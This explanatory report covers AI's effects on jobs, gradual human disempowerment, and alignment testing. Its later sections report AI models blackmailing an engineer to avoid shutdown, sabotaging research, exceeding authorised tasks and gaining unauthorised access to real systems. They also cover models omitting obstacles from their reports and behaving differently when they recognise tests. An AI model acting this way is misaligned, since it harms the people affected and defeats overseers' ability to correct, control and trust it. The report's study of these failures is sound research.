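The machine that replaced the ten workers did exactly what the firm wanted. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it has direct alignment but lacks social alignment, because the workers lose more than the firm gains. They class job displacement as an externality (a cost that falls on people who never agreed to it) when AI removes jobs without creating enough new ones. Harmful displacement is therefore a failure of social alignment, even if the AI system works as its operator intends.

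Not all displacement counts as harmful. If the machine cost $700,000 instead of $900,000, the firm would gain $300,000 and the workers would still lose $200,000. Someone who adds up everyone's consumption would approve of the machine, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off might object unless the firm compensated the workers. Korinek and Balwit discuss both standards and note that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed, no way of combining individual preferences into a complete ranking for society is generally satisfactory.

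They respond by limiting social alignment to choices on which people broadly agree. An AI system fails the test only if it does something most of society would reject. This makes the concept usable, but the test cannot be used to decide the most disputed cases of job loss. Those have to be settled through laws and elections, which is a problem if automation also weakens people's influence over governments.

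### From job loss to loss of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose influence step by step as economies and states stopped needing their labour. Under this hypothesis, humanity could become unable to direct its own future even if every AI system followed its instructions. Many other accounts of loss of control involve AI systems that deceive people or seize power suddenly.

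The argument starts with why institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens in these ways. This claim has historical support, though dependence is hard to separate from other causes of democracy, such as ideas and wars.

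The next step is an assumption that AI replaces most human labour, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a wage path inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, so it requires something close to AGI, not just better versions of current tools. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people could lose some influence earlier, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

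If wages shrink, people have less power as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as stable for over a century, although Acemoglu and colleagues report that it fell from 58% to 52% of US national income between 1981 and 2016. Without large-scale redistribution, firms would produce less for people who live on wages and more for whoever has the money.

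Power would pass at first to the owners of AI, who are also human. The argument so far therefore shows how most people could lose power to a few, as the Turing Trap also describes. For humanity as a whole to lose power, the owners would have to hand over their decisions to AI too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force them to, because AI would decide faster and a firm that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. This is plausible for routine decisions, but there is much less evidence that owners would give up control over their companies' purpose.

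A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own people, but automated forces might not refuse. A government could also use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

The main evidence for this step comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly overstated for Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. Saudi Arabia better fits a milder version of the hypothesis, in which a state can provide for its citizens and still give them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it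 discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive resource wealth. But Norway still needs and taxes its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state stopped needing them.

Redistribution might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on payments from the state, the state would gain power over them as their own influence over it declined. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. Taxing early makes sense, but it would also make governments more dependent on revenue from AI, which the paper warns about. A tax that slowed displacement, or paid into funds that citizens owned directly, would carry less of this risk.

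Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but most economic activity no longer relates to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

To count as an existential risk, the loss must also be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this means people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Even large-scale takeover of human tasks by AI does not meet this condition if people can still reverse it. Permanence is the least supported part of the argument because no society has gone through anything comparable.

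### Resistance and slow adoption

People might resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Workers organise, voters demand new laws, and fear of a technology can change how it develops before it arrives. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The people at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

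Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different effects. Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment, and accepts that events could follow the gradual path for years before unrest interrupted them.

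This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment is the default outcome, but it is weaker as reassurance. Machine-breaking had little lasting effect, and the weavers' earnings fell anyway. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers' leverage would shrink as AI became able to do their jobs. Resistance would have to succeed fairly early and lead to laws or ownership rights that lasted after that leverage was gone.

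The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the change would be fast enough to overwhelm institutions. In a 2025 essay they describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations cannot safely use everything AI can do in a laboratory. Firms have to reorganise around a new technology, and in fields such as medicine they have to show that it is safe. In their view, people would remain in charge and spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and checking the results.

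In Korinek and Suh's model, slow adoption would help workers because investment would have time to keep up with automation. Wages would still fall eventually if machines came to do everything. Slow adoption is also consistent with gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition.

The deeper disagreement is about whether people would keep supervising AI once supervision became expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and regulators to insist on it, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually reduce it. Within one country, a law requiring every firm to keep people in charge would remove the advantage of dropping them. Countries that compete for military and economic power would have to agree on such a rule and be able to check that others followed it.

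## What employment data show about AI and jobs

Theories in which job loss erodes people's influence assume that AI replaces most human labour. Employment records up to mid-2026 show nothing on that scale, but in the United States and parts of Europe, employers have been hiring fewer young people into the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, partly because similar declines happened in earlier downturns without it.

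### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The sample is large enough to separate software developers aged 22 to 25 from those aged 41 to 49, while the main US household survey has too few respondents to do this reliably.

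ADP's records don't show who uses AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five groups by their exposure to it. Their main exposure score comes from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which used GPT-4 to rate the tasks in each occupation. A task gets full weight if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require additional software (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

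Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. That is a mild slowdown at most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the rest, there would have been 110 in 2026 for every 100 that young people held in 2022. There were 89, which is 19% fewer. The fall in exposed jobs therefore accounts for only about half of the headline 19%, and growth in the other occupations accounts for the rest.

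Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while a gap in hiring has opened between the two groups. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with "suggestive evidence" that layoff rates are higher among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

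Pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious relationship with exposure. These figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so some pay cuts could be missing from the data.

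If AI harms workers by reducing hiring, most of the people affected never had the job. A firm that decides not to create a position lays nobody off and may never advertise anything. Economists can't count such jobs directly, so they estimate how many people firms would otherwise have hired, and the result depends heavily on which occupations they use for comparison. Job advertisements are only a partial solution, because they miss positions that firms never advertise and include some that firms don't intend to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI has encouraged employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

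### What the August 2026 revision changed

The study has had three headline figures in a year:

| Version | Latest data | Headline shortfall, ages 22–25 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | More and less exposed jobs within the same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | More and less exposed jobs within the same firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | More and less exposed jobs across the whole sample |

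On the new measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The earlier figure of 16% for 2025 measures something different, so it cannot be compared directly with the 19%.

The number of young people in jobs exposed to AI can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a software company that employs many of them may stop hiring because borrowing has become expensive. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) therefore compares changes in the number of young workers in exposed jobs with changes in the number in other jobs at the same firm. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally.

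The November estimate was a decline of 15 log points, a logarithmic measure of relative change, which equals a fall of about 14% in exposed employment relative to other employment. The published 16% appears to come from converting in the other direction, which gives how far other employment is above exposed employment.

For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in many missing occupations, since about 30% of the records lack a job title. The result of the simple comparison across the sample remained, but the result within firms weakened. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from 11.7 log points in the first version to 5.3, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The decline in the next most exposed fifth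 remained, at 12.8 log points. Looser rules give declines of 6.8 and 11.3 log points respectively, both statistically significant.

This weakens the case that AI caused the decline. If it had, the most exposed occupations would probably show the largest fall within firms, but they now show a smaller fall than the next most exposed group. The simple comparison requires fewer modelling choices, but it doesn't remove the effects of trouble at particular firms.

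### Automation and augmentation in usage records

Exposure scores don't distinguish tasks that AI could take over from tasks it could help with. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic compiles from conversations with its model Claude. The index links conversations to occupational tasks and classifies them as automation, augmentation or neither.

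Occupations with a higher share of automation also tend to account for more Claude use. In the group with the highest share, the average occupation accounts for 0.73% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.05% in the lowest group. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues include automation, augmentation and total use in the same regression.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference is about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Augmentation has no clear relationship with young people's employment, but is associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the analysis with usage data from September 2025 to April 2026, automation is associated with growth about 8 points lower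 for the youngest workers.

This age pattern is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect automated occupations more than augmented ones. But a conversation shows only what a user asked for, not what the employer did with the time saved. A programmer who asks Claude to write code may count as automating a task while keeping the job and finishing more projects. The index also covers only one company's products, and its first release covered only the consumer app. Meng and Chen's estimate of the same contrast in public survey data points in the same direction, but it is imprecise and sensitive to trends from before ChatGPT.

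Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations has also tended to fall more in states that use Claude more for the size of their workforce. It fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and the states with the lowest use had the smallest decline. Differences in industry could explain some of this, since states with many technology firms probably have both more Claude users and more exposure to a slump in technology hiring.

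Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces young workers more easily because they rely on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. To test this, the researchers had a language model score 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, while older workers did better in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young people is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

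### Interest rates, the pandemic and other possible causes

Education is one of several rival explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each one, and the table shows the resulting percentage-point gap in employment growth between workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and those in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
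|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, but adjusting for them barely changes the gap. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software and finance. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is more persuasive evidence against rates as the explanation.

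Firms may also have hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose, compared with the least exposed, until mid-2020, when it was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall brought it back to its old level by November 2022, but a correction can't easily explain the remaining 17 or so. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference. Still, exposed occupations were already losing ground when ChatGPT appeared, so it is hard to know how far that trend would have continued without AI.

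Adjusting for education makes the most difference, cutting the gap by half or more. None of the estimates that include this adjustment is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One interpretation is that something other than AI hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is good at the things people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range. Young people's employment also diverges by exposure in occupations that employ few graduates, which is some evidence that problems specific to graduates don't explain the whole gap.

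Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for changes in junior hiring than the table suggests. Working from home may make employers less willing to take on inexperienced people, and many remote jobs are also exposed to AI. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York considers remote work a driving force behind rising unemployment among young graduates. In a 2026 paper using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler find that the relationship between AI and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same method to ADP's records, the relationship with AI persists and the one with remote work fades. Because the same method gives opposite results on different data, it remains unsettled whether AI or remote work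 better explains the changes in junior hiring.

The comparison with past recessions is the most serious challenge to the AI explanation. Meng and Chen use government industry records to measure young people's employment in exposed industries relative to both other industries and older workers. It fell by about 16% in the latest period, compared with about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% around the recession of 2008–2009. Language models played no part in the two earlier declines. Young people in these industries seem to do badly whenever employers cut back.

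The latest decline does differ in two ways. In the earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. This time their employment seems to have risen slightly, though that estimate is imprecise. The decline is also larger than in most periods without a downturn. Meng and Chen conclude that young people's access to exposed jobs has probably weakened, but they cannot tell from the data whether AI is the cause.

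The decline may also be smaller across the whole economy than among ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. But in education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, while ADP shows it growing more slowly. Part of the difference between the sources comes from changes to the survey's population estimates. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young American workers, but the decline in white-collar industries does not appear to be specific to ADP's data.

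Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. On whether AI is causing these changes, they write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, unemployment among new graduates should have been unusually high in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu looked for this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who were no longer enrolled in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they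 compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among young graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking, so they also counted these "sidelined unemployed". Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

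This result is compatible with the 19% shortfall. Out of 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's sample in November 2022, about 570 would have been in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall leaves 507 of those jobs, while 10% growth raises the 430 jobs in other occupations to 473. Total employment for the age group is therefore 980, a fall of only 2%, even though exposed jobs are 19% below where they would be if they had also grown by 10%. The shortfall mostly reflects a change in which occupations young people work in, with only a small part due to fewer of them working.

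Unemployment figures also undercount the damage. A graduate who hoped to be a software developer but works in a shop counts as employed, and one who returned to university because nobody was hiring is no longer in Fairlie and Wu's sample. The payroll study covers non-graduates too, including those in exposed jobs such as receptionist and bank teller, whereas a study of graduate unemployment includes non-graduates only as a comparison group.

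Fairlie and Wu's method is also better at detecting a sudden change than a gradual one. They compare 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had been closing off entry-level jobs since 2023, their baseline would already include part of the effect. Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect.

Graduates were not doing well in absolute terms. Zahn (2026), in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, cites New York Fed figures showing unemployment of 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% overall. Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly identical. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has also risen over the past three years for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A general hiring slowdown explains that better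 than AI does, though AI could be making it worse for some graduates.

*Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, also finds that employment falls as AI exposure rises, but only among younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment is slight.

### Firms that adopted AI

A high exposure score does not mean that any employer uses AI, so comparing firms that adopted it with firms that didn't is a more direct test of the AI explanation. The most detailed such study comes from Denmark.

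Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours, then compared how these changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and non-users.

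They found no effect on either, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% after two years. The same was true of daily chatbot users and of people who said the tools saved them a lot of time. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use employed no fewer people than those that didn't.

Early-career employment has nevertheless declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as it has in America. Early-career workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of around 8%. If firms were replacing juniors with chatbots, the decline should be larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but it was not larger there. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. Even if every one of them had the largest fall consistent with the data, a third of a percentage point, that would explain only 0.14 points of the decline, or less than a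 quarter.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI had already displaced many young workers by the end of 2024, but it has two gaps. Employers might stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this as a possible cause, along with the wider economy. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't would miss this effect. Firms that use AI well might also take business from firms that don't, so that the jobs disappear at the non-adopters. The same comparison could then make AI appear to protect jobs.

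Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers whether chatbots had affected their earnings. About 98% of users and more than 99% of non-users said they had not. If AI were pushing down pay across these occupations, non-users would probably have noticed. But everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations when Statistics Denmark drew the sample in June 2024, so it provides almost no evidence about people who had lost a job or never found one.

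The content of people's jobs did change. Most chatbot users (85%) spent some of the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% at workplaces without such initiatives. These tasks are a small example of the new work that economists expect to offset automation. Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation because they have found better pay, so chatbots may explain only part of the difference.

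A much larger study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), finds a shift towards experienced staff. It covers 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The researchers infer that a company has adopted generative AI when it advertises jobs that involve using the technology. They then look at the company's foreign affiliates, because a parent company's decision to adopt AI is less likely to depend on the job market in each country where it has an affiliate.

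After adoption, the junior share of the workforce falls at these affiliates compared with similar ones elsewhere, mainly because they employ more senior people. If an office with 40 junior and 60 senior employees adds 10 more seniors, the junior share falls from 40% to about 36%, but no junior has lost a job. A falling junior share is therefore poor evidence of displacement by itself. Chandar and Klein Teeselink find suggestive evidence that total employment grew modestly. Their method misses companies whose existing employees start using AI without the company advertising for it.

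American studies disagree about whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers. Meng and Chen cite work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring at adopting firms. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, in which entry-level employment grew by 12% over two years at the firms that invested most in AI. Humlum told NPR that heavy users of AI tools "are hiring more than anyone else". This growth is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of juniors, but it doesn't prove that AI creates entry-level jobs, because fast-growing firms can afford both more software and more staff.

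In France, employers have cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer permanent contracts are also ending, and firms that report intensive AI use have about the same total employment as other firms. This resembles the American pattern, in which people with jobs keep them while newcomers find it harder to get hired.

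*AI and the Labor Market* (2026) describes an early indicator of AI's effects on work, built by the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute. Employment of early-career workers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while total employment is stable. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, said, "We see no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI." Several countries have the same pattern, which makes a purely American cause, such as a change in US tax law, less likely. It doesn't rule out causes that these countries share, including the pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work.

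### The lag between what AI can do and what firms use

Timing is a problem for both sides of the argument. In the November 2025 version of the payroll study, young people's employment in exposed occupations starts to diverge most clearly in late 2022 and early 2023. Few firms had changed how they worked by then, and the models of the time could not do most junior jobs. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing and said that until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in technology and has an interest in defending it, but his point about timing is sound. AI could have reduced hiring that early, but mainly by changing employers' expectations, which are hard to detect in payroll records.

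The lag also makes the other results less reassuring. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before firms had AI agents that could work for hours with little supervision. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work for its effects on graduates to be detectable, and their study covers only the first few months of that year. Employment could be affected years after AI becomes capable of the work, because firms need time to reorganise around it and may wait for staff to leave instead of dismissing them.

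The American gap grew by another four points in the year to June 2026, which is consistent with such a delayed effect. If the decline were only a correction after the pandemic, it should have levelled off by now. But slow hiring across the economy could also have kept the gap growing, since people entering the job market depend most on new openings.

Better data could separate these explanations. Meng and Chen call for records of when employers recruit, replace and dismiss people, linked to how much AI each employer used beforehand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make that link because ADP's data don't identify the firms. Danish records come closest to providing it, and extending them past 2024 would show whether the null result holds for the AI agents that firms use now.

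## What tests and usage data show about whether AI serves people

Researchers study whether an AI system follows its developer's intentions mainly by putting models in invented situations and recording what they do. To learn whether the people who use AI end up better off, they run trials with volunteers and analyse real conversations. Employment records can't settle either question, because they only show who has a job. Developers have become fairly good at removing bad behaviour that they know how to test for, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. The trials have found benefits for users, along with some harms that users tend not to notice.

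### Training Claude not to blackmail people

In 2025, Anthropic tested how AI agents from several developers behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately removed every harmless way for the agent to reach its goal, and models generally took an ethical route when they had one. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

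*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. Most of the experiments used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The test measured how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three combined, Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

Their first attempt was the obvious one. They trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values worked much better. So did a small set of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, even though the AI was not the one being tempted. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word.)

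| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists and gives ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate was 19%.

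Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without email or other tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The researchers then trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the improvement lasted through later rounds of training.

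Training directly on the dilemmas improved the model's score on them but not on separate automated audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A developer that trains a model on its own test can therefore stop detecting a problem that the model still has.

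The study's most encouraging result is that the advice training carried over to a broader audit. This shows that developers can sometimes change how a model behaves in situations they never trained it for, though not how far the change extends. The model still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, which suggests that it had not fully taken on the character Anthropic wanted. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

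### Better scores and new faults at OpenAI

OpenAI's results from autumn 2026 show that one version of a model can be worse than the last. The September announcement *GPT-6 Astra* called it the company's most aligned model. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

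Later that month, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision is stronger evidence than any published score that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, because the company gave up a planned release.

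OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

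An agent's failure to report an obstacle is much more likely than blackmail to affect an ordinary user, though it sounds minor by comparison. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to summarise twelve months of invoices, and the file for one month is missing. If the agent leaves this out of its summary, the accountant has no reason to look for the gap.

### When a model recognises the test

A low failure rate in tests is only reassuring if the model behaves the same way outside them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, which will look like a tenfold improvement even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of real situations.

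These figures are invented, but the problem is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how hard it can be to explain an improvement in AI models' behaviour. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved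 better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

A model can also become more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Testers therefore can't assume that a model always behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

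Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk.

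### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that their known misbehaviour would do little harm. It also considered severe misalignment across all situations very unlikely, and expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the remaining danger.

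Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

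Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

If risk is low only because a model is weak, that reassurance no longer holds when a stronger model arrives. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) describes most current models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The case for low risk therefore depends on measuring capability accurately, which is becoming harder. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure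 Claude Mythos* reports that METR was reaching the limits of its method.

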